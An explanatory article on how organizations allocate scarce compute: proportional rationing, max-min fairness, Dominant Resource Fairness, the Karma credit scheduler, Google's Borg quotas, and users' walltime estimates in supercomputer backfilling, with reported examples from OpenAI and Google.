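# Internal markets, transfer pricing and auctions for allocating compute inside an organization

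## Why do units ask for more compute than they need?

Compute is the processing power an organization can use, including chips, the memory and networks that connect them, and the hours they run. For AI, the chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or purpose-built ones such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A university with a shared cluster, a bank with a trading floor and a risk department, and an AI company with both researchers and paying customers must all decide who gets machine time, because people want more of it than the machines can supply.

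The supply of compute hardly changes in the short run. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company's computing supply reflected choices he had made in 2024, and that Google plans two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. Google did lease some short-term capacity to help customers, but a team that runs short this month will mostly have to get its chips from another team.

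A *unit* is any team, division or AI agent that requests compute from a shared supply, and the *centre* is the headquarters, committee or system that decides how to allocate it. Units have *private information*, which is knowledge about their own needs that the centre cannot observe directly. A unit knows roughly how many chips its experiment takes, how long the run will last and how much it would lose by running a smaller version, while the centre sees only the request. If larger requests tend to bring more chips and carry no penalty, the unit has a reason to send an *inflated request*, one that overstates the quantity, duration or value of the compute it needs.

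A centre can set a *quota*, a fixed amount of compute that a unit may use. It can also set a *transfer price*, which is what one part of an organization charges another for an internal good or service, and let the units decide how much to buy. Units may pay from their ordinary budgets or in *credits*, an internal currency that usually buys only compute. Economists call any rule that turns the units' reports into an allocation and any payments a *mechanism*. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no unit can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This condition is demanding because it must hold even when all the other units lie.

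A strategy-proof mechanism can still allocate compute badly. If a centre ignores requests and gives every unit the same number of chips, no unit can gain by lying, but the unit with the most urgent work gets no more than the unit with the least. It is hard to use what the units know without giving them a reason to distort it.

### Proportional rationing

The most natural rule for a shortage fails badly on this count. Under proportional rationing, the centre adds up all the requests and gives each unit the same fraction of what it asked for. With 100 chips to hand out, a unit that requests *r* chips out of a total of *R* requested receives 100 × *r*/*R*. (A fraction of a chip can stand for a share of its time.)

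Suppose unit A needs 60 chips, unit B 40 and unit C 50, a total of 150, but the centre has only 100. If each unit asks for what it needs, the centre can meet two thirds of each request.

| Requests by A, B and C | Total requested | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 50 (all honest) | 150 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 120, 40, 50 (A doubles) | 210 | 57.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
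| 120, 40, 100 (A and C double) | 260 | 46.2 | 15.4 | 38.5 |
| 120, 80, 100 (all double) | 300 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 100, 100, 100 (all at a ceiling of 100) | 300 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

By doubling its request, A gains about 17 chips, all taken from B and C, which reported their needs accurately. If C doubles its request too, B is left with 15.4 chips when it needs 40, and has to choose between reporting honestly and getting its work done. If B then doubles its request as well, all three get exactly what they got before anyone exaggerated.

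The units are back where they started, but the centre can no longer tell from their requests how much compute they need. A total of 300 may mean that they need 300 chips, or that they need 150 and have learned to inflate their requests. If the centre orders next year's hardware based on that total, it may buy twice what the work requires. Halving every request would not change the allocation, because the same factor appears in *r* and in *R* and cancels. Marking down only suspected units would work if the centre's suspicions were right, but would leave an honest unit short of compute if they were wrong.

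Doubling was only an example, and the rule lets units inflate their requests further. If B and C stay honest, A has to request 135 chips to get the 60 it needs (135 out of 225 is 60%). But the three true needs add up to more than the supply, so at least one unit is always short and can get more by raising its request, which means the requests never settle. In practice the centre sets some ceiling, for instance that no unit may request more than the whole supply of 100. All three then request 100 and receive 33.3 each, which is again the equal split that the centre could have made without collecting requests.

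The example assumes that a unit benefits from every extra chip up to its true need, and that it faces no penalty for asking. The second assumption is often only partly true. A manager who notices in March that a unit left half its January chips idle may hold it against the unit in April, and units know this. That discourages them from inflating requests where the centre can see the waste, which depends a good deal on what the unit has overstated.

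### What units overstate, and why

A unit overstates *quantity* when it requests 120 chips but needs only 60, as in the example above. It overstates *duration* when it books a machine for 24 hours to run an eight-hour job, or keeps its chips for weeks after a project has ended. It overstates *value* when it claims that its project matters more to the organization than it does.

The centre can meter the chips and hours a unit uses and compare them with its request. This check is imperfect, because a unit that fears losing its allocation can keep the chips busy with work of little use. The centre cannot meter the value of a project, however. To judge whether a project deserved its chips, the centre would have to know both what it yielded and what the refused project would have yielded with the same chips, which cannot be observed because the refused project never ran.

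Units also give up nothing by saying they value something highly. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their most capable coding agents for three months, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a median answer of 30% of their team's compute. The researchers may well have meant it, but they did not have to give up any compute, whether they said 10% or 60%. If a centre allocated compute based on such answers, units would soon give larger ones.

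Besides deceit, one reason units ask for more compute than they need is to insure against shortage. A unit that expects the centre to cut its request, or to take chips back halfway through, will ask for extra. AI companies have given their researchers reason to do this. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their work as a result, according to Andrew Dai, a former researcher there. Bloomberg reported his account in May 2026, in an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, 20% of the compute the company had secured up to then. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that the team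 never got it and received far less through a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Neither report shows anyone padding a request, but both show why a sensible team leader might do so.

Some companies that buy compute from outside suppliers also sign contracts for more capacity than they need, as a hedge against not finding any later, according to a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, which Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. These companies pay for the hedge, whereas a unit with a free allocation leaves the cost of spare chips to the organization. One-year rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, have risen 60% over the past year, according to the same report.

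Units also ask for more compute than they need because it can bring larger projects, more staff, promotions and status. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that "the carrot of compute and promo" draws researchers towards large language models even when their interests lie elsewhere. Companies also use compute to retain staff. Anna Goldie, formerly of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), said the company offered her more compute when she was about to leave to found a startup. If people can get more chips by threatening to resign, allocation depends partly on bargaining power, and units have another way to make their work look valuable.

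The last reason is uncertainty, which can lead even a truthful unit to ask for too much. Suppose a unit thinks it equally likely that it will need 40 chips or 80, so that it needs 60 on average. If it isn't charged for idle chips and a shortage would delay its work, it will ask for 80, and on average 20 will sit idle. Those idle chips are *slack*, compute granted beyond what the work requires. If the centre charges 6 credits for each chip booked, the unit has to weigh the chance that it won't need the extra 40. Since it will use them only half the time, it will book them only if a chip in use is worth more than 12 credits to it.

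Startups also have to forecast how much compute they will need, and they sometimes get it wrong even with their own money at stake. The Wall Street Journal found some that had expected demand for their products to surge and had to resell leftover capacity when it didn't. Forecasting error alone will therefore produce some requests that look inflated in hindsight. If an organization punished every such request, units would mostly learn to hide their doubts.

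These motives call for different remedies. A unit that pads its request as insurance will pad less if the centre keeps its promises, or if the unit knows it can get chips later at short notice. A higher price may only make it pay more for the same padding. Guarantees don't deter a unit that wants to be bigger, and charges deter it only if the unit itself bears the loss. Units that are unsure of their needs gain most from being able to revise a request, or hand back chips, as they learn more. The centre usually faces all these motives at once and cannot tell from a request which one is behind it.

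### How OpenAI and Google decide

The best-known AI companies allocate compute mainly by hierarchy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its process in 2025, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the French technology site Clubic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, then in charge of applications, decided how to split the GPUs between research and applications. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share. Below them, a small team moved hardware from projects that were ending to projects that were starting. In Brockman's example, someone asks a member of that team for GPUs for a new project and learns that five other projects are winding down. The team's job exists because projects keep their GPUs for a time, and someone has to find the chips that will soon be free. Brockman described the process as one of pain and suffering because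 every team that asks for GPUs has something impressive to show.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the research side in more detail in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. Compute is allocated according to the ranking, which also shows the research staff of about 500 what the priorities are. Chen said that more compute goes to exploratory work than to training OpenAI's final models. He agreed that people do all they can to get GPUs from him, and mentioned "backroom deals".

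This method has considerable advantages. Two people who see all 300 projects can notice that two teams are duplicating each other's work, or that a dull piece of engineering is holding up five glamorous projects, which no single unit's request would reveal. They can ask awkward questions, and they can back a line of work before it has much to show, as Chen says OpenAI did with its reasoning models. But their attention is limited. To get through 300 projects in one to two months, Chen and Pachocki would have to assess roughly eight to fifteen every working day if they did nothing else. For most projects, they must rely on what the projects' advocates tell them, and those advocates are competing for the chips.

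In Big Technology's 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that deciding how to allocate compute inside OpenAI gets more painful over time. Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы* reports that by autumn 2026 he was running OpenAI's Applied division, which presumably puts him on the applications side of the split he had described.

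Google has to divide its compute among more claimants. It uses the same kinds of chips to serve Google Cloud customers, run its search engine and train its Gemini models. The company described its method as a rigorous, ongoing process that balances the needs of today's customers and users against long-term research. Goldie told Bloomberg about having to ask some ten layers of management for permission. Dai said that people who want more compute now often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leadership finds those easier to believe in. Researchers who do this are not lying about their projects, but they are choosing what to propose based on what leadership is known to prefer, and leadership may never hear of the ideas they thought it would reject.

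Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Wall Street Journal. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He soon left for OpenAI. The other project may have been a better use of the compute, but other team leaders will have learned that they can lose an allocation and that knowing Brin can help them get compute.

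Accounts conflict over which part of Google has been winning the contest for compute. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and AI industries, argued in August 2026 that the Gemini and Cloud divisions had fought over compute quotas and that Cloud had won. By EconoTimes' summary, Pichai said in October that DeepMind's research and frontier-model development have first call on Google's compute, that the company plans for its other businesses after that, and that it forgoes short-term revenue as a result. The two claims are hard to test against each other because Pichai gave no figure for the compute assigned to research or for the revenue forgone, and having first call doesn't show how much compute research receives. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, had expressed frustration about how little compute went to long-term research,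 which is compatible with plenty going to the next Gemini.

These accounts show that the chips are scarce, that allocations can be withdrawn, and that units can get more compute by lobbying for it. These are most of the reasons a unit might have to request more than it needs. None of the accounts includes an estimate of how much units at either company inflate their requests, and it is quite possible that nobody there knows.

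Having executives rank projects is one of many ways to allocate compute. Organizations have also tried quotas and schedulers that give each unit a standing share. Some use charges, which range from a monthly statement of what a unit's usage cost to a full internal price. Economists have designed payments under which a unit does best by telling the truth. Other organizations ration compute by funding only projects that promise a high return, and so turn down some that would have paid for themselves. Some hold auctions in credits. For example, the former Google Brain laboratory let its researchers buy chips at prices that moved with demand, and Google now runs a Quota Marketplace for its training chips.

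## Can a fair-share scheduler resist inflated requests without prices?

A scheduler is software that decides which jobs run on a shared cluster and when. Many schedulers divide capacity by *max-min fairness*, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible without giving any unit more than it requested. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues noted in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk, that versions of it are used by the Linux process scheduler and by the fair scheduler in Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets on many machines. Max-min fairness handles inflated requests far better than proportional rationing does, without charging for capacity.

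Suppose the centre has 100 chips and units A, B and C need 70, 20 and 30. The scheduler raises all three allocations together from zero. At 20 chips each, B has everything it requested, so the scheduler raises only A's and C's allocations. At 30 each, C also has everything it requested. The scheduler has now handed out 80 chips, and the last 20 go to A, which ends with 50.

| Requests by A, B and C | A receives | B receives | C receives |
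|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 30 (all honest) | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 100, 20, 30 (A inflates) | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 70, 40, 30 (B inflates) | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| 70, 100, 30 (B inflates further) | 35 | 35 | 30 |

A runs short, but asking for more doesn't help it, because it already receives whatever the others leave. Under proportional rationing, the same inflated request would have raised its allocation from 58 chips to 67. B can get more chips by inflating its request, but only chips it doesn't need. So no unit gains by overstating its needs, and the rule is strategy-proof. It also guarantees every unit an equal share if it wants one, so A can't fall below 33.3 chips, whatever B and C claim.

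The guarantee does not prevent waste. In the third row, B claims 40 and holds 15 idle chips that A would have used. B is no better or worse off, so it will ask for the extra chips if it thinks there is even a small chance it will need them. Max-min fairness caps what a unit can get by inflating its request, at 35 chips in this case, but does not penalize the inflation.

The rule also takes the list of units as given. If A registers as two units that need 35 chips each, the four units receive 26.7, 26.7, 20 and 26.7, and A's total rises from 50 to 53.3. A centre can counter this by giving each team a fixed weight, so a team with weight 2 gets twice the share of a team with weight 1 when both are short. But somebody has to set the weights, and teams will lobby for larger ones.

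### More than one resource

Jobs need processors, memory and network capacity as well as chips, and they need them in different proportions. Older schedulers often ignored this and divided each machine into identical slots. In a talk, Ghodsi and colleagues gave two examples, from unnamed companies, of users responding sensibly to whatever number a crude scheduling rule measured. A cloud provider set separate quotas for the two stages of a Hadoop job, "map" and "reduce". Some users found that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, say 80% of the time, and users wrote loops just to keep the processors running.

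Ghodsi and colleagues proposed *Dominant Resource Fairness* (DRF) as a remedy. A unit's *dominant resource* is the resource whose total supply it takes the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its *dominant share*. DRF applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares.

In the standard example, users A and B share a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPUs. If A runs *y* tasks and B runs *z*, their dominant shares are equal when 2*y*/9 = *z*/3, or *z* = 2*y*/3. The tasks then use *y* + 3*z* = 3*y* CPUs, so the 9 CPUs run out at *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. A receives 3 CPUs and 12 GB, B receives 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant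 resource.

If A instead claims that each of its tasks needs 2 CPUs, DRF gives each unit half of its dominant resource, and A gets 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB. Each task really needs 4 GB, so A can run only 2.25 tasks, compared with three if it had been honest. By lying, A has lost memory it needed in exchange for CPUs it can't use.

Adding prices would not by itself have given this protection against inflated requests. Ghodsi and colleagues compared DRF with a scheme in which every unit starts with an equal share of each resource and trades at market prices. In the same cluster, if B claims that its tasks need 2 GB when they need 1 GB, its share of the CPUs rises from 55% to 60%. B gains because, with only two traders, each one's stated needs affect the prices. The effect should shrink as the number of units grows.

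The claim that DRF is strategy-proof depends on strong assumptions. Each unit must need its resources in fixed proportions and care only about how many tasks it can run. Tasks must also be divisible, so that half the resources for a task give half its benefit. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) thought the original proof might not hold for units that don't need every resource. Under the same assumptions, their paper *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* gives a proof that covers this case, allows for weights and shows that groups of units can't gain by lying together.

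### Tasks that cannot be divided

DRF's guarantee against inflated requests fails when tasks can't be divided, such as a training run configured for 512 chips that can't start on 256. It fails even with a single resource. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. A cluster has room for four identical tasks, and units A and B each have plenty to run. DRF hands out one task at a time to whichever unit has the smaller share, so each unit runs two. If B instead bundles its work and claims that one of its tasks needs three times as much as it really does, the scheduler fills the cluster with one task from A and one bundle from B, which lets B run three real tasks while A runs one.

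Metering B's usage would not expose the inflated request, because B uses everything it receives. As Metin points out, the scheduler might have to inspect the task itself to detect that it is three tasks in one.

The gain depends on the size of the bundle relative to the cluster. If the cluster has room for 400 tasks and B again bundles them in threes, B gets 201 instead of the 200 it would get by reporting honestly. If B claims to need 300 at once, it gets 300 and A gets 100. A ceiling on request size would limit the damage, but it would also shut out any unit that really has a job of that size, such as a large training run.

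Metin's alternative calculates each unit's equal share in advance and rounds it down to whole tasks. In the four-task example, the bundled request doesn't fit into B's half of the cluster, so B gets nothing. A still gets its two tasks, and half the cluster sits idle unless the centre adds a step to hand out what is left. A unit that really needed three quarters of the cluster would also get nothing. Parkes and colleagues had already proved that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. When tasks are indivisible, no strategy-proof rule can both guarantee every unit the value of an equal split and leave no usable resources idle.

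### What strategy-proofness costs

Even with divisible tasks, a strategy-proof rule can waste capacity. In *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, Lou and Luo (2026) measure this waste by comparing the sum of the units' dominant shares under each rule with the highest sum that a fair allocation can achieve. They count an allocation as fair if every unit is at least as well off as under an equal split and no unit prefers another's allocation.

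One of their examples has three units and two resources. For every 10% of the first resource, unit 1 needs 4% of the second and unit 2 needs 2%. Unit 3 needs 2% of the first for every 10% of the second. DRF gives each unit a dominant share of 5/11, or about 45%, for a total of 1.36. The best fair allocation gives them about 33%, 51% and 76%, for a total of 1.61. It limits unit 1 to an equal split because unit 1 uses twice as much of the second resource as unit 2 for the same benefit. A rule that reaches the higher total has to favour some units because of the proportions they report, which can give units a reason to misreport those proportions.

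With two resources, removing that temptation reduces the total only slightly. Lou and Luo construct a strategy-proof rule under which the best fair total is never more than 1 + 1/*n* times what the rule achieves, where *n* is the number of units. With 20 units, the best fair total is at most 5% higher. With three or more resources, the loss can be much larger. For any strategy-proof rule that guarantees every unit an equal split, the best fair total is, in the worst case, *m* times what the rule achieves, where *m* is the number of resources. Randomizing the rule doesn't help. A centre that allocates accelerators, processors and memory could therefore lose two thirds of the best fair total in the worst case, though the loss on an ordinary day may be far smaller.

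These totals treat a unit's share of a resource as equally valuable whatever the unit does with it. Neither max-min fairness nor DRF requires units to report how much their work matters, so the centre doesn't have to deal with inflated claims about value. But an urgent project and one pursued out of idle curiosity get the same allocation if their needs are the same.

### Credits for waiting

The rules so far ignore past allocations. A unit that leaves its chips to others in January has no better claim in February than one that took all it could get, so it has little reason to give anything up. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) designed a scheduler that keeps a record of past allocations. They illustrate the problem with three units, A, B and C, that share 6 slices of a resource in each of five rounds. Each unit needs an average of 2 slices per round, but C needs little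 at first and a lot in the last two rounds. Max-min fairness, applied separately in each round, gives A 10 slices in total and C only 5.

Karma guarantees each unit a fraction of its equal share and puts the rest in a common pool. A unit that needs less than its guaranteed amount donates the difference to the pool and earns one credit for each donated slice that another unit borrows. A unit spends one credit for every slice it borrows. Each round, all units also receive free credits to make up for the part of their share that went into the pool. When borrowers want more than the pool holds, Karma serves the unit with the most credits first. When the pool holds more than they want, Karma lends donated slices first, starting with those of the donor with the fewest credits. Borrowing a slice always takes one credit, however scarce slices are, so credits set priority based on past donations and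 borrowing rather than acting as a price.

In the example, each unit starts with 6 credits, has a guarantee of 1 slice and receives 1 free credit per round.

| Round | Slices to A, B and C | Credits of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

By the fourth round C has 11 credits and takes all three slices in the pool. Each unit ends up with 8 slices.

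Karma addresses the problem of the idle chips that B held under max-min fairness. A unit that borrows 15 chips it doesn't need spends 15 credits on them, and the units it deprived move ahead of it in the queue. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that a unit cannot increase its total useful allocation by overstating its needs in any round, and that groups of units cannot do so together. But the penalty deters only units that expect to run short later. A unit whose needs are always small will accumulate credits that it can't spend on anything else, so it loses nothing by wasting some of them.

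A unit can sometimes gain by asking for less than it needs, because holding back now raises its priority for a later round when competition will be fiercer. This can increase its total by at most half, and only if it knows what all the other units will need in future. Few units would take the risk, because a wrong guess can leave a unit with as little as a third of what honest requests would have brought when there are four units, and about a fiftieth when there are 100.

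The proofs cover only the version of Karma with no guaranteed share, but the experiments guaranteed each unit half of its equal share. *Credit Fairness* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the version with a guarantee is strategy-proof. The result weakens with several resources. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) studies a form of DRF that takes past allocations into account, and finds that a unit can gain by lying, up to a limit set by how differently the units value a resource.

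To test Karma, Vuppalapati and colleagues replayed 15 minutes of memory use by 100 customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company, and reallocated the memory every second. Under fixed equal shares, the best-served customer got 7.8 times the throughput of the worst-served. Max-min fairness reduced the ratio to 4.3, and Karma reduced it to 1.8. Max-min fairness and Karma both used about 95% of the memory, so Karma's greater equality did not come from leaving memory idle. The team then had some simulated customers hoard memory by always requesting at least their equal share. When hoarders switched to honest requests, the fraction of their needs that Karma met rose 1.17 to 1.6 times.

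These are good results for memory that can be reassigned every second. They are weaker evidence about people, since the hoarders followed a fixed script and nobody was trying to beat the system. Also, a team that has spent two days setting up a training run on 500 chips can't give them up for a few seconds and then take them back.

### Priority and quota in Google's Borg

Google took a different approach in Borg, the system that runs most of its software on clusters of typically about 10,000 machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system uses priorities when there is more work than the machines can take. Every job has a priority in one of four bands, which are, from highest to lowest, monitoring, production (services such as Gmail and web search), batch jobs and "best effort" work such as testing. Borg can kill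 a lower-priority task to make room for a higher-priority one, but it does not kill one production task to make room for another, since that could set off a chain of evictions.

With priority alone, every team would have a reason to label its work as production. Borg therefore also requires quota, which lets a team request up to a set amount of each resource at a set priority, usually for some months. For example, a team might have quota for 20 TiB of memory at production priority in one cluster until the end of July. Borg immediately rejects a job if its owner lacks the quota for it. Teams buy their quota, and it costs more at higher priorities, so Borg does use prices. Google sells only as much production quota as its machines can supply. Verma and colleagues say that this use of quota reduces the need for policies like DRF.

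Google's cluster manager, Borg, does not stop teams from asking for too much. Google encourages them to buy only the quota they need, but many overbuy production quota to protect themselves against a shortage when their services attract more users. Google responds by overselling quota at lower priorities and giving every team unlimited quota at the lowest. Much of the capacity that teams have bought but aren't using can then go to batch and test jobs, which Borg kills if the owners need the capacity back. This wastes less hardware while still protecting the owners against shortages.

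Low-priority users have also adapted, but by understating their needs. A batch job that requests very little processor time is easier to place, and can then use whatever is spare on its machine. Verma and colleagues report that 20% of tasks below the production band request less than a tenth of a processor core. On many academic clusters, users must also state how long a job will run, and they pad that figure too.

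Overselling works because Borg can take the capacity back. A low-priority job may wait indefinitely for a machine, and Borg may kill it at any time once it is running. Tasks can request a warning to give them time to save their work, and they get one about 80% of the time. These terms suit a job that can restart easily, but a team with a long training run and a deadline will still want production quota and have reason to buy more of it than it needs.

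## Why are users' estimates of job running time so inaccurate?

Unlike Borg, most academic supercomputers don't interrupt one job to make room for another, so their schedulers can plan ahead only if they know when each job will finish. Users therefore request a maximum running time for each job, called its *walltime*, after which the scheduler may stop it. They usually overstate it, often by a large factor. The scheduler also records each job's actual running time, so researchers can measure the overstatement for each job.

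### How backfilling uses the walltime

The simplest batch scheduler starts jobs in the order they arrive. A large job at the head of the queue has to wait until enough machines are free, and the machines already free stand idle in the meantime. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001) report in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* that supercomputers using this rule were typically busy only 50–80% of the time.

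*Backfilling* puts smaller jobs into the gaps. The scheduler uses the walltimes of the running jobs to work out when the first job in the queue can start, and reserves machines for that time. It then goes down the queue and starts any job that fits on the free machines and will end before the reservation begins. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States introduced this method in a scheduler called EASY, which reserves machines only for the first job in the queue. A more conservative version gives every waiting job a reservation. Both versions rely on jobs ending within their walltimes, so the scheduler kills jobs that exceed theirs. A killed job loses its work unless the program has saved its state.

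Suppose a cluster has ten machines and it is 9:00. Job 1 will occupy six of them until 13:00. Job 2 is first in the queue and needs all ten for five hours, so the scheduler reserves them from 13:00 to 18:00. Job 3 needs four machines. Its owner expects it to take three hours, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will take five.

| Walltime requested for job 3 | Start | If it needs 3 hours | If it needs 5 hours |
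|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 9:00 | ends at 12:00 | killed at 12:00 |
| 4 hours | 9:00 | ends at 12:00 | killed at 13:00 |
| 5 hours | 18:00 | ends at 21:00 | ends at 23:00 |
| 10 hours | 18:00 | ends at 21:00 | ends at 23:00 |

Raising a job's estimated running time from three hours to four doesn't delay the job, and neither does raising it from five to ten. Only crossing the four-hour threshold does, and the user may not know where that threshold is. On a quiet cluster, a longer estimate causes no delay.

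*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a report on sharing Britain's research computers, treats the walltime as "self-selected insurance" against the job being killed. In its model, the user knows only how likely each running time is, and chooses the walltime with the highest expected value of *V* − *κW* − *h*. Here *V* is the value of the job, which is zero if the job is killed, *W* is the wait in hours, *κ* is the loss from each hour of waiting, and *h* is any penalty the centre imposes afterwards.

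With no penalty, requesting three hours for job 3 is worth 0.9*V*, and requesting five is worth *V* − 9*κ*. The longer request is better if *V* is more than 90*κ*, meaning the result is worth more than 90 hours of waiting. If the centre charges *α* for each unused hour, the longer request also costs 1.8*α* on average, because it leaves two hours unused nine times out of ten. On a quiet cluster with no such charge, the longer request is always better.

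### How much of the requested time jobs use

Mu'alem and Feitelson compared requested and actual times for about 175,000 jobs at three sites that ran IBM's SP2 supercomputer: the Cornell Theory Center, Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Depending on the site, 4–13% of jobs used exactly the time their users had requested. Few of these were accurate forecasts, because the scheduler had killed about 95% or more of the jobs when their time ran out. Some users may have planned for this, since a program that saves its state can run for the longest slot allowed and continue in another. Mu'alem and Feitelson put the share of planned kills at one in four at most, at the Swedish site. Many other jobs used almost none of their requested time, apparently because they crashed on starting.

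Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, a job was about as likely to use 10% of its requested walltime as 90%. If the distribution were even, half the jobs would use less than half the time their users requested. The pattern was the same for every popular walltime. A two-hour request was therefore of little use for predicting a job's running time, beyond indicating that it would probably not exceed two hours.

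Users also favour round numbers. *Modeling user runtime estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2006) found that about 90% of jobs shared the same 20 estimates. This hurts backfilling in particular. If a 40-minute gap opens and every waiting job has an estimate of an hour, the scheduler can't use the gap, even if half of those jobs would finish in ten minutes.

### Padding or ignorance?

The insurance model explains why users who know the odds would pad a walltime, but it doesn't show that users know the odds. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004), in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, tried to separate deliberate padding from not knowing the running time. They asked users for estimates with no threat of their jobs being killed, and offered a reward for accuracy. About half the users gave a better estimate, but overall average accuracy did not improve substantially.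 The thesis *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing* reports that average inaccuracy fell only from 61% to 57% when users had no incentive to pad and some incentive to be accurate. It treats this as a refutation of the "Padding Hypothesis", the common belief that users add a margin to a figure they know.

If users had been hiding good forecasts, most of the error should have disappeared once honesty carried no risk and earned a reward. Little of it did, which suggests that ignorance matters more than strategy. The test isn't perfect, because people who have just written down "four hours" may stay close to it when asked again, and a modest reward may not persuade anyone to look up how long last week's jobs took.

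Looking up the running times of past jobs would often make estimates more accurate. Supercomputer users tend to run the same programs repeatedly, and their successive jobs take very similar amounts of time. The centre has all those times in its logs, so it may predict running times better than users do, even though economists usually assume that a unit knows its own needs better than the centre does.

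### Why bad estimates seemed to help

For some years, better forecasts looked pointless because schedulers sometimes did better with less accurate estimates. Mu'alem and Feitelson replayed the logs of the three sites with estimates of different quality. They measured *slowdown*, the time from submitting a job to its completion divided by its running time, with an adjustment for very short jobs. At the Swedish site, under conservative backfilling, average slowdown was 89.7 with users' own estimates and 68.7 with perfect ones. It fell to 50.0 with estimates drawn at random between the true running time and twice that time. Doubling users' estimates reduced slowdown by 14–23% across the three sites. Under EASY, doubling had a smaller effect, and in San Diego it increased slowdown.

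Doubling works because jobs end earlier than their estimates. Suppose the first job in the queue needs a whole cluster. A four-hour job has been running on half of it for two hours, and the other half has just become free. With perfect estimates, the scheduler calculates a gap of two hours and admits only jobs that fit it. With doubled estimates, the four-hour job is listed as eight hours, so the calculated gap is six. A three-hour job, now listed as six, fits. The first job in the queue then waits three hours instead of two.

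Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson showed in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* that the benefit came from letting short jobs overtake in this way, which delayed the job that was first in line. Doubling perfect estimates helped more than doubling users' inaccurate ones. A scheduler can also favour short jobs explicitly, by keeping the reservation for the first job in the queue and filling the gaps with the shortest jobs first. The thesis on users and schedulers also contradicts the older finding. It scored schedules by how much users said they valued prompt results and found that inaccurate estimates made performance worse.

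### Predicting from history

Mu'alem and Feitelson tried replacing users' estimates with predictions from the log. They predicted each job's running time by averaging earlier runs by the same user, with the same program and number of machines, and adding a margin of one and a half standard deviations. The predictions were better than the users' estimates overall, but 19% of jobs ran longer than predicted, and the scheduler would have killed them. Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that the approach was not feasible.

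Tsafrir and colleagues avoided this problem by using the user's walltime to decide when the scheduler may kill a job, and the prediction for everything else. The prediction is the average running time of the user's last two completed jobs, whatever those jobs were. If a job runs longer than predicted, the scheduler switches to the user's walltime.

They tested this in simulations using logs from four machines. Accuracy, measured as the smaller of the predicted and actual times divided by the larger, rose from 31–47% to 60–62%. Average waits fell by 18%, and by 23% when the scheduler also filled gaps with the shortest jobs first. The share of jobs that started after their reserved times rose from 0.1–1.5% under plain EASY to 1.3–3.8%, because a backfilled job could run longer than predicted. However, the worst delays became less common, and in San Diego the average delay among late jobs fell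 from 513 minutes to 92.

This makes a job's place in the schedule depend less on how much the user pads the estimate, but it gives users a new way to manipulate the scheduler. A user could run two trivial jobs just before a long one, so that the scheduler predicts a short run and fits the long job into a gap. The simulations can't show how many users would do this, because the users in the logs had no reason to try. Basing the prediction on more than two past jobs would make the trick harder.

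PBS Professional, a widely used commercial scheduler, has supported this approach since 2017 through a "soft walltime", according to a presentation by MetaCentrum (2018), the Czech academic computing grid. The administrator supplies a predictor, but the user's original estimate still determines when a job is killed. *Improving Accuracy of Walltime Estimates in PBS Professional Using Soft Walltimes* describes experience with a real deployment.

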